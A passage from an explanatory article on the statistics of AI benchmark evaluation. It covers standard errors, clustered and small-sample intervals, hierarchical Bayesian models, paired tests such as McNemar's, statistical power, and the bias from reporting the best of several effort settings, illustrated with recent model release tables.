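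Published figures sometimes give a hint of how much of the variation is within tasks rather than between them. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 88.0% on SRE-Bench in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If the model had an 88% chance on every task, the second figure would be almost 100%. The actual figure is close to that, so most of the variation on SRE-Bench is probably within tasks.

A tester with the full results can get the standard error by averaging each item's trials, taking the standard deviation of those n averages and dividing by √n, without estimating V and W separately. An interval for benchmark accuracy uses only the within-item part of the variance, W/(nK), which requires at least two trials per item to estimate.

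Readers of a release table rarely have per-item results, but they can still bracket the standard error for generalized accuracy. The binomial formula gives a lower bound when every trial is counted as independent and an upper bound when only the items are counted. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools on ArXivMath, with 49 problems and four runs, so its standard error is between 2.0 points (196 trials) and 4.0 points (49 items).

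Miller also advises against making the model less random by lowering its "temperature", the setting that controls how freely it varies its choice of words. On a true-or-false test where the model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from 0 to 1, a temperature of zero turns every chance into certain success or certain failure. This removes the within-item part of the variance but triples the between-item part, from 1/12 to 1/4. The expected score can also shift, as in another of Miller's examples, where it rises from 67% to 75%. Unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature, even a precise score describes a different system from the one they meant to test.

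### Related questions

Items can also depend on each other. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong. Each passage and its questions form a cluster. The usual formula treats the questions as independent, so it underestimates the standard error.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. The tester takes each question's deviation from the overall average and adds up the deviations within each cluster. The tester then squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, they add up to a larger standard error, and the whole cluster counts as little more than one observation.

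Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (exam questions about passages) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. Accounting for this clustering triples the standard error, so the questions carry about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. Clustering barely matters on RACE-H, which also has several questions per passage. A reader therefore can't guess the size of the correction from the test's format.

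Repeated trials of the same item form a cluster, just as questions about the same passage do. Miller warns against pooling all the answers to all the questions and calculating one standard error from the total. When every item has the same number of trials, clustering by item gives practically the same result as averaging each item's scores first.

Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under each score, along with the number of questions and, where applicable, clusters. Miller also recommends choosing the size of a test in advance and comparing models question by question, which the next section covers.

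### Small benchmarks

An interval of two standard errors on each side of a score relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few items or the score is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers 19 of 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 85% to 105%. A model that answers all 20 correctly gets a standard error of zero, which would mean that its true success rate is known exactly.

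A less obvious problem is that the formula uses the observed score in place of the true rate. When a strong model has a lucky run, its score is too high and its standard error too small, and both errors make the interval more likely to miss the true rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to measure how often intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

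Averaging over all success rates understates the problem for frontier models, which often score near 100%. If a model's true success rate is 97% on a test of 100 independent items, the usual interval contains that rate only about 80% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend one of two replacements for a single score on independent questions. The Wilson interval, from 1927, tries out each possible true rate, calculates the standard error at that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. For an observed score s and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

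(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A Wilson interval is centred slightly closer to 50% than the score itself, and it never shrinks to zero width or extends beyond 100%. The earlier range of 57% to 93% for 13 of 16 participants is a Wilson interval.

Their other recommendation is Bayesian. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first, then after S successes in N questions the updated distribution is a standard one called Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S). The range between its 2.5% and 97.5% points is a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, an interpretation many people wrongly apply to confidence intervals.

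GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good test case. If it means 40 of 41 problems with one trial each, as the published figures suggest, the methods give these intervals:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 92.8% to 102.3% |
| Wilson | 87.4% to 99.6% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible at first | 87.4% to 99.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 87.1% to 99.9% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but Bowyer and colleagues find it wider than necessary in practice. All three alternatives give a lower end more than 5 points below the usual formula's.

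When the simulated questions came in clusters, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct intervals on small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave correct intervals at every test size. It had some advantage because the simulations drew their data from the same distributions it assumed. When the assumptions didn't match the simulated data, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones.

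Miller recommends using the central limit theorem and Bowyer and colleagues recommend avoiding it, but the choice makes little difference on tests with thousands of questions. Even for 80 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson interval is 71% to 87%, while the usual formula based on the theorem gives 72% to 88%. The choice matters for scores near 100% and on tests with a few dozen items. For scores in the middle of the range, counting repeated trials as if they were separate items distorts the interval far more than the choice of formula does.

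### A hierarchical model

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for data with several layers, developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It describes results as a hierarchy, with trials inside items, items inside topics such as a type of coding problem, and topics inside broader domains. A flat analysis either lumps the topics together or treats each one as unrelated to the rest.

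In a hierarchical Bayesian model, each topic has its own success rate, but the rates within a domain come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread the model also estimates. When a topic has few results, the model also relies on results from other topics in the domain, which moves the topic's estimate towards the domain average. This is called partial pooling. The software draws thousands of sets of success rates that fit both the data and the priors. For each rate, the tester reports the narrowest range that contains 95% of the draws.

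One demonstration used 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's estimated success rate was 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance was roughly 65%, midway between the two domains. Neither figure is an error, since the plain average weights every question equally and the hierarchical estimate weights every domain equally.

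Luettgau and colleagues also argue that conventional error bars were misleadingly narrow in this example, but they compared bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide by definition. The binomial formula gives 95% intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, nearly the same as theirs. For a single score on a thousand or more independent questions, their more complex method barely changes the interval.

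The case is stronger for agents, where one task can cost hundreds of dollars and testers have little data. The researchers ran four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with about 10 repeats per task. On most tasks, a model either succeeded every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fit these results better than one that didn't.

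*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* followed up by comparing the hierarchical approach with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. That stability is useful if testers must stop early, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior also keeps estimates steady when there is little data.

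The usual objection to the method is its use of priors. Luettgau and colleagues accept that priors add a choice, but point out that the tester states it openly and others can criticise it. They suggest using mild priors and checking before the analysis that the priors imply believable scores. The method also needs the result of every trial, which release announcements don't include.

### Two Terminal-Bench scores

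Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives standard errors for two similar benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks, ranging from computational biology to formal proofs. Anthropic ran 10 trials per task for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 15 for the other models, and states a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 has 70 tasks from scientific research. Anthropic ran 10 or 12 trials per task and states a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

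The table compares these figures with the lowest and highest values the binomial formula can give for generalized accuracy. The lowest comes from treating every trial as independent, and the highest applies if the model either solves a given task on every trial or fails it on every trial.

| Benchmark and model | Score | Trials | Lowest | Highest | Stated by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 1.6 to 2 |
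| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Science, Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 700 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Science, Opus 5 | 29.0% | 840 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Science, Fable 5 | 24.7% | 700 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the stated range matches the formula for independent trials for all four models. For Fable 5.1, the formula gives √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990), or 1.6 points. Using 66 instead of 990 gives 6.1 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the stated errors are about twice what independent trials would give and well inside the possible range.

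Anthropic doesn't state its formula for either benchmark, so the match is an inference. Anthropic attributes the larger error on the science test to "strongly bimodal" tasks. A given model solves two-thirds of them either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the tasks. This explains the large error on the science test, but not the small one on Terminal-Bench 4.0. If Fable 5.1's chances of solving each of that benchmark's 66 tasks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the standard error would still be about 3.8 points.

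An error of 1.6 points would be right for generalized accuracy only if Fable 5.1 had nearly the same chance of success, about 56%, on every task. Even an error of 2 points would require the chances to have a standard deviation of only about 10 points, which is hard to believe for tasks in such different fields. Anthropic more likely pooled the trials on one benchmark, which Miller had warned against, and allowed for differences between tasks on the other. For a ProgramBench chart elsewhere in the card, Anthropic does say that the intervals come from the variation across tasks.

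Fable 5.1's score of 55.8% has a 95% interval of about 53% to 59% if the standard error is 1.6 points, 48% to 63% if it is 3.8 points, and 44% to 68% if it is 6.1 points.

Anthropic could object that it ran every task in the benchmark, so it has no task sampling to account for. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on using language models to select papers for literature reviews, similarly treats a complete set of classified abstracts as a population rather than a sample, and asks anyone who reports a confidence interval to say which population it concerns. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that a repeat of a benchmark test would use the same problems, so differences between problems are not sampling noise. MathArena, the platform that maintains ArXivMath, also treats its questions as fixed. According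 to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), its intervals should cover a model's expected score when testers run it again on the same questions.

The objection is correct for a claim about those 66 tasks. For that claim, even 1.6 points is slightly too large, because pooling counts some of the differences between tasks as noise. If the tasks' chances of being solved were evenly spread, the right figure would be 1.3 points. Anthropic makes a comparison of this kind when it notes that the public leaderboard's score of 51.8% for Opus 5 is within the noise of its own 52.3%. Both runs used the same tasks, so only the variation between runs matters.

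The objection fails when the claim is about coding or science in general. Another team testing command-line work would have written a different set of 66 tasks, and some models would have scored higher on them, so the interval has to allow for that variation. Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the tasks were a random sample of the work users care about.

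The choice of target also changes how to read the 3.5-point gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science. The gap is about one of Anthropic's stated standard errors, but those errors mostly reflect the choice of tasks, which was the same for both scores. If each score came from 700 trials, random variation between trials would give the gap a standard error of at most 2.5 points. The gap could still be due to chance, but a difference in the test setup becomes more plausible.

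## How to test whether one model beats another

When two models are tested on the same benchmark, the best test of a claimed lead is a paired comparison, which matches their results item by item. Comparing the two scores and their error bars is easier but can miss a real difference.

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 500 items once. A solves 400 (80%) and B solves 385 (77%).

| | B solves | B fails | Total |
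|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 370 | 30 | 400 |
| A fails | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

### Why overlapping intervals don't prove a tie

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 76.5% to 83.5% for A and 73.3% to 80.7% for B. Each interval contains the other model's score, so many people would call this a tie.

Even with separate samples, overlapping 95% intervals don't rule out a significant difference, as the earlier example with standard errors of 4 points showed. Scientists often assume they do. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* describes informal polls in which a large majority took overlapping bars as a sign that two methods were equivalent.

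*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives two rules that do work for separate samples. The difference between two scores is significant at the 0.05 level if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and it isn't significant at that level if either interval contains the other score.

When both models take the same items, only the rule about intervals that don't overlap still holds. The standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, so the difference is always significant when the intervals don't overlap. But the standard error of the difference can be smaller than either separate one, so A and B can differ significantly even though each interval contains the other model's score, as they do in this example.

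### The standard error of a paired difference

An unpaired comparison combines the two standard errors, 1.79 points for A and 1.88 for B:

SE = √(1.79² + 1.88²) = 2.6 points

The 95% interval for the 3-point gap is then about -2 to 8 points, with a p-value of 0.25. This result doesn't show that the models are equal, since the interval also includes a lead of 8 points.

The calculation treats A and B as if they had taken different tests, even though they answered the same items. Much of the uncertainty in each score comes from which items the benchmark includes. An unusually hard set would lower both scores and leave the gap about the same. Pairing removes this shared part of the error.

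To pair the results, the tester subtracts B's score from A's on each item. The difference is 1 on the 30 items that only A solved, -1 on the 15 that only B solved, and 0 on the other 455. The average difference is 15/500, or 3 points. The variance is the average squared difference minus the square of the average:

45/500 − 0.03² = 0.0891

Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.33 points, about half the unpaired one. The 95% interval is about 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. In general, if the models disagree on a share d of the items and the gap is g, both written as fractions, then

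SE = √((d − g²) / n)

Miller gives an equivalent formula that uses the correlation r between the two models' item scores:

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is 0.74. If a lab published r beside its standard errors, anyone could use the formula to calculate the paired interval. Miller recommends that reports give the gap, its paired standard error, the interval and the correlation for each pair of models.

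Miller gives an example with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought wins two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon wins the third by 2.5. Only Galleon's lead is significant, though a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought. Galleon's lead is significant because it comes from 5,000 separate questions. One of Dreadnought's wins comes from 164 questions and the other from 250 questions that each appear in several languages.

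If each model attempts an item several times, the tester averages each model's scores on that item before subtracting one average from the other. The tester can then analyze these differences with the same methods used for single scores, including the clustered formula for related questions.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, published in 1947, gives a p-value for paired results marked right or wrong. It leaves out the 455 items that A and B both got right or both got wrong, since these don't help to show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 45 items would be equally likely to favor A or B. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15.

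The exact version has three steps:

1. Count the items that only A solved and the items that only B solved, here 30 and 15.
2. Calculate the probability of 15 or fewer heads in 45 tosses of a fair coin, which is 0.018.
3. Double it to allow for a lead in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.036.

*MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this test to compare a Yiddish language model with a version of Llama, and names the Python function that runs it, `scipy.stats.binomtest`. For A and B, the call is `binomtest(30, 45, 0.5)`.

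The exact McNemar test gives fewer false positives than its significance level allows, which makes it more likely to miss real differences. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it at the 0.05 level in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. It gave a false positive 2% of the time on average, although that level allows 5%.

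Fagerland and colleagues recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of exactly the observed split from the two-sided p-value. For A and B, that lowers the p-value from 0.036 to 0.026. The mid-p test never exceeded the 5% limit in their scenarios. They also accept a simpler version for large samples, which divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

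z = (30 − 15) / √45 = 2.24

This gives a p-value of 0.025. In their scenarios, its false-positive rate exceeded 5% fairly often but never went above 5.4%. They advise against the exact test and against a "continuity correction" that makes the simple version about as cautious as the exact test. The correction is still used, for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026).

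A is significantly better than B under all these versions, but they can give different answers in closer cases. In a medical study that Fagerland and colleagues reanalysed, 21 children had a lung test before and after a transplant. Seven children's results changed in one direction and one child's changed in the other. The simple version gives a p-value of 0.034 and the exact test gives 0.070, so a tester should choose the version before seeing the results.

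### The paired bootstrap

McNemar's test needs right-or-wrong marks and one result per item. The paired bootstrap also handles partial credit and averages over several trials, and it produces an interval as well:

1. Make a table with one row per item and both models' scores in each row.
2. Draw 500 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some rows appear more than once and others not at all.
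3. Calculate the gap between the models in the drawn rows.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
5. Take the range from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of the 10,000 gaps.

For A and B, the range is again about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The tester must draw whole rows, because drawing A's and B's scores separately would discard the pairing and bring back the wider interval of -2 to 8. If the items come in clusters, the tester draws whole clusters.

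The library that Chandrahas presents also offers a permutation test. For each item, the test randomly flips the sign of the difference between the two models' scores, which is equivalent to swapping the models' names on that item. It then counts how often the shuffled overall gap is at least as large as the real one. When each model answers each item once and is marked right or wrong, this amounts to McNemar's exact test done by simulation.

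### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will find a true difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%.

To be significant, an observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An estimate has an 80% chance of falling no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors for the test to have 80% power. Putting the paired standard error into this condition and solving for the number of items gives

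n = 2.8² × (d − g²) / g²

If two models disagree on 9% of items, as A and B do, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 780 items. For a 1-point gap, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 − 0.0001) / 0.0001, or about 7,000 items, which is about nine times as many.

Solving the same formula for g gives the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true gap that a test on the benchmark would detect 80% of the time. This minimum depends heavily on how often the models disagree. Two models that each score around 80% with unrelated errors would disagree on about 32% of items.

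| Items | Models disagree on 9% | Models disagree on 20% | Models disagree on 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 16 points | 21 points |
| 200 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 2,500 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

For 50 items and 9% disagreement, the formula gives 11 points. But models that disagree on 9% of items can't be more than 9 points apart, so a 50-item benchmark can't reliably separate them.

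A benchmark of a few hundred tasks, with one trial per task, is unlikely to confirm gaps as small as Claude's leads over GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding rows. Those leads were at most 1.1 points.

Running more trials per question helps only up to a point. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing from one trial to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7, but unlimited trials would lower it only to about 6. Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, but an arithmetic error makes this figure too high. With the stated correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences is 1/12, not 1/9, which gives about 730 questions. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable.

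*Music I Care About* (2026), which builds music tests for language models, drew subsets of real questions to estimate the smallest gap between two models' scores that a test can detect. That gap was 30 points with 15 questions, 6 points with 300, and 2 points with 1,500. Each estimate used ten subsets, so a single benchmark of the same size would detect only larger gaps.

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) considers a test with 500 items, a true gap of 2 points and models that agree on 90% of items. Its power is only about 25%. The significant gaps it finds are on average 1.9 times the true gap, because only samples that happen to overstate the gap reach significance. With 2,000 items, power rises to nearly 80% and the average significant gap falls to 1.1 times the true gap.

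Card and colleagues also examined 57 claims of improvement on GLUE, an older set of language tests. They estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about half of the gains would have been significant. On the smallest test, with 147 items, the average claimed gain was 1.7 points, but the minimum detectable difference was 5.3 points.

These calculations are for planning a test. Repeating them afterwards with the observed gap adds no information beyond the p-value.

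### Why readers can seldom run the paired test

A paired test requires both models' results on every item, but release announcements give only averages. The lab may not have the item-level results either, if it copied a rival's score from the rival's own publications and the rival didn't release them.

Even when both sets of results are available, their items may not match. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and compared the results with HELM's official records item by item. This revealed two problems that an average would have hidden. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but had no items in common. On another, the official records for one model contained only empty answers, which had scored zero.

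Pairing also can't correct for different test conditions. Batzner and colleagues cite an older model, LLaMA 65B, that scored 63.7% on MMLU in one harness and 48.8% in another. A paired test would show a significant difference between those two runs, even though the model was the same.

### What averages can still show

Averages do limit how much two models' errors can overlap. B failed 115 items and A failed 100. At one extreme, B failed everything that A failed plus 15 more, so they disagree on only 15 items. At the other, they never failed the same item and disagree on 215. The interval for the 3-point gap depends on where between these limits the truth lies:

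| Overlap between the models' errors | Items on which they disagree | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 15 | 1.5 to 4.5 points |
| As in the invented results | 45 | 0.4 to 5.6 |
| As predicted from older tests | About 75 | -0.4 to 6.4 |
| Errors unrelated | 169 | -2.1 to 8.1 |
| None | 215 | -2.7 to 8.7 |

The middle row uses a formula that predicts how often two models agree, based on their scores. Card and colleagues fitted it to the results of ten models on GLUE. Agreement may be quite different for today's models and for tasks that take an agent an hour. Still, the prediction is a reason not to assume the 9% disagreement in the invented case.

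A large enough gap between two models is significant no matter how many of the same items they both get wrong. For two models that average about 80% on 500 items, with each model run once, the gap must be at least about 5.5 percentage points.

Other leads are too small to be significant, however much the two models' results overlap. Even if every disagreement favours the same model, the exact test requires at least six disagreements and the mid-p test at least five. With one trial per item, a lead of four items or fewer therefore fails both tests, however large the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's 10-point lead on FrontierMath, for example, is probably a lead of four problems.

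Between these limits, the unpaired interval is a sensible default. Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others, so the true paired interval is usually narrower. Chandrahas used this reasoning when reanalysing nine models' MMLU averages. The five gaps between neighbouring models that were significant without pairing should stay significant with it, and some of the other three might become significant. But the narrowest interval in the table is unlikely, because chance alone makes scores differ on some items. On one HELM benchmark, Batzner and colleagues' reruns matched the official scores for the same models on only about 92% of items.

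### Who publishes item-level results

HELM releases records for each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) lists it among large collections that also include the Open LLM Leaderboard and Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. The paper reports that some of these collections release item-level details, in varying formats. It also introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Individual research groups publish such data too. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* includes the scores of all 19 models on every item, so anyone can rerun its comparisons.

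Batzner and colleagues' own archive holds results for 22,235 models and has an optional file for item-level scores, but much of its data comes from leaderboards and papers that report only averages. Across the 31 source formats, an average of only 30% of entries include the number of samples behind a score.

According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, every benchmark run produces item-level results, but testers routinely discard them once they have the average. The extra work of publishing them is mostly converting, checking and uploading files.

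A more serious objection is that publishing test questions could contaminate future models. The paper suggests restricted access or a delay before release. A paired test needs only item numbers and scores, so a lab could publish those and keep the questions and answers private, provided that every tester used the same numbering.

### When a test is unnecessary

Testing every gap in a release table would be pointless, because many gains between generations of models are far larger than chance could explain. *IRC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models identify people, places and other entities from hints in personal memories, compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 8B. GPT-4o solved 892 items that Llama missed, while Llama solved 203 that GPT-4o missed, so GPT-4o's lead is clear without a p-value.

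When the gap between two models is large, their average scores can be enough to show that one beats the other. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap of about 28 points. The standard errors of the two scores are at most 6.0 and 5.2 points. Even with the worst possible correlation between the two models' results, the standard error of the gap is at most the sum of these, 11.2 points. That gives a 95% margin of error of about 22 points, which is smaller than the gap.

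The gain between generations is less clear on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the same two models are 14 points apart. If each model either always solves or always fails a given task, and their errors are unrelated, the margin of error on that difference is about 17 points. If their chances of solving a task are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it is about 10. Anthropic's item-level results would show whether the gain exceeds the margin.

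A significance test is most useful for comparing close rivals, and a claim to have the best model usually depends on such a comparison. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing software tests, made 90 pairwise comparisons of leading models and found 56 significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons. On one set of tasks in the programming language Rust, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did not differ significantly (p = 0.64), though both clearly beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) likewise found significant differences between most pairs of models but not between those with nearly equal scores.

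## What choosing the best result does to a ranking

A p-value or confidence interval is accurate for a comparison that the tester chose before seeing the results. Labs often choose afterwards which benchmarks to put in a table and which effort setting or version of the model to report. Rankings also involve choosing afterwards, because first place on a leaderboard goes to whichever of many models scored highest. Each choice favours scores that luck has raised, so the published figures tend to be too high even if the lab ran every test properly.

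### Choosing the rows

Suppose a lab compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 separate benchmarks. Each comparison has a 5% chance of producing a p-value below 0.05. The chance that none of them does is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 64%. Half of these false alarms favour the rival, and the lab is unlikely to advertise those. The chance of at least one in the lab's favour is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%.

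Labs rarely require a lead to be statistically significant before they include it in a release table, which makes wins easier to find. A lab that compared its model with an equally good rival on 40 benchmarks would lead on about 20 of them, and could report only those.

OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-6 Astra. Of the 27 rows in OpenAI's table that include another company's model, Astra leads on 21, ties on one and trails on five. On Humanity's Last Exam it trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 7.8 points. Still, 21 leads out of 27 would be much stronger evidence that Astra is better in general if someone else had chosen the rows. OpenAI labels eight of the table's 40 rows "internal", and outsiders can't tell how many other internal tests it ran. Pre-registration would make that number public, and econometricians have tests for detecting signs of missing results.

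### Choosing the effort setting

Below the table, OpenAI notes that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." If a model performs equally well at five effort settings and the lab reports the highest of five independent scores, the reported score will be on average about 1.2 standard errors above the true score. On the invented benchmark of 100 items, where the standard error is 4 points, the reported score for a model with a true success rate of 80% would average nearly 85%.

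The bias is usually smaller than that because every setting is tested on the same items. As in a paired comparison, only the error that differs between settings contributes to the bias. If the scores of any two settings correlate at 0.74, like those of the invented models A and B, that error is about 2 points.

| Equally good settings tried | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess if each setting takes its own 100 items | Excess if all take the same 100 items |
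|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 7.5 | 3.8 |

Even 2.4 points is more than any of Claude's leads over Astra in OpenAI's coding rows. However, the bias nearly disappears if one setting is far better than the others, because that setting would win on almost any set of items. More effort often raises scores, so the bias from choosing among effort settings is probably smaller than the table suggests.

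Whether it is fair to report a maximum also depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A user who can buy every setting, and knows which one suits a task, can reach the highest true success rate among them. For that user, a score from a weak default setting would understate what the model can do. But according to OpenAI, customers couldn't buy the reasoning level that produced GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.5% on the browser vulnerabilities. OpenAI also notes that it tested its models in a research environment or through its API, and that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. If the best setting changes from row to row, a customer who uses one setting for everything won't get the performance in the table.

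Even when the highest true rate is the right target, the highest observed score overestimates it. To avoid this, the lab can split the items at random, choose the setting on one half and report its score on the other. The reported score is then less precise. With 500 items and a success rate of 80%, halving the sample increases the standard error from 1.8 to 2.5 points. Running the winning setting again on the same items keeps the full sample but fixes only part of the problem, because the setting may have won by suiting those items.

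A lab can also set a rule in advance for which results to report. Anthropic's highest-effort rule for the Claude Fable 5.2 table leaves little room for selection, except on FrontierCode 2.0, which is exempt from the rule.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Testers who make many comparisons usually correct for this by requiring smaller p-values. Holm's method, from 1979, limits the chance of making even one false claim to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With five comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/5, the next at most 0.05/4, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit and treats that comparison and all later ones as not significant.

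The Benjamini-Hochberg method, from 1995, instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among those the tester makes. With five comparisons, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with limits of 0.05 × 1/5, 0.05 × 2/5 and so on. The tester finds the largest p-value within its limit and declares that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value. For independent tests, this keeps the false discovery rate at or below 5%.

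The methods can disagree sharply, as in this invented case:

| p-value | Holm limit | Significant? | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | No | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.024 | 0.0167 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
| 0.300 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

Holm's correction suits a headline that would be wrong if a single win were false. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a long table whose readers can tolerate a few mistaken leads. Either way, the correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the announcement.

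Chandrahas used Holm's method to reanalyse the MMLU scores of nine models. The scores came from Meta's paper on Llama 3 and ranged from 69.4% to 89.9% on 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant: Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3).

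Without a correction, these three gaps would all be significant, with p-values of about 0.029, 0.025 and 0.017 under the usual formula for separate samples. They are the largest of the 36 p-values, so Holm's method compares the smallest of them with 0.05/3, or 0.0167, and it is slightly too high. Chandrahas estimated the p-values by simulation and got a corrected value of 0.065 for all three. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the formula's p-values would make all 36 differences significant.

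The reanalysis therefore shows only that the evidence is too weak to support the whole ranking with at most a 5% chance of any error. Chandrahas also notes that the source table doesn't show whether all the models ran under the same harness, a problem that no correction for multiple comparisons can fix.

### How much luck is in first place

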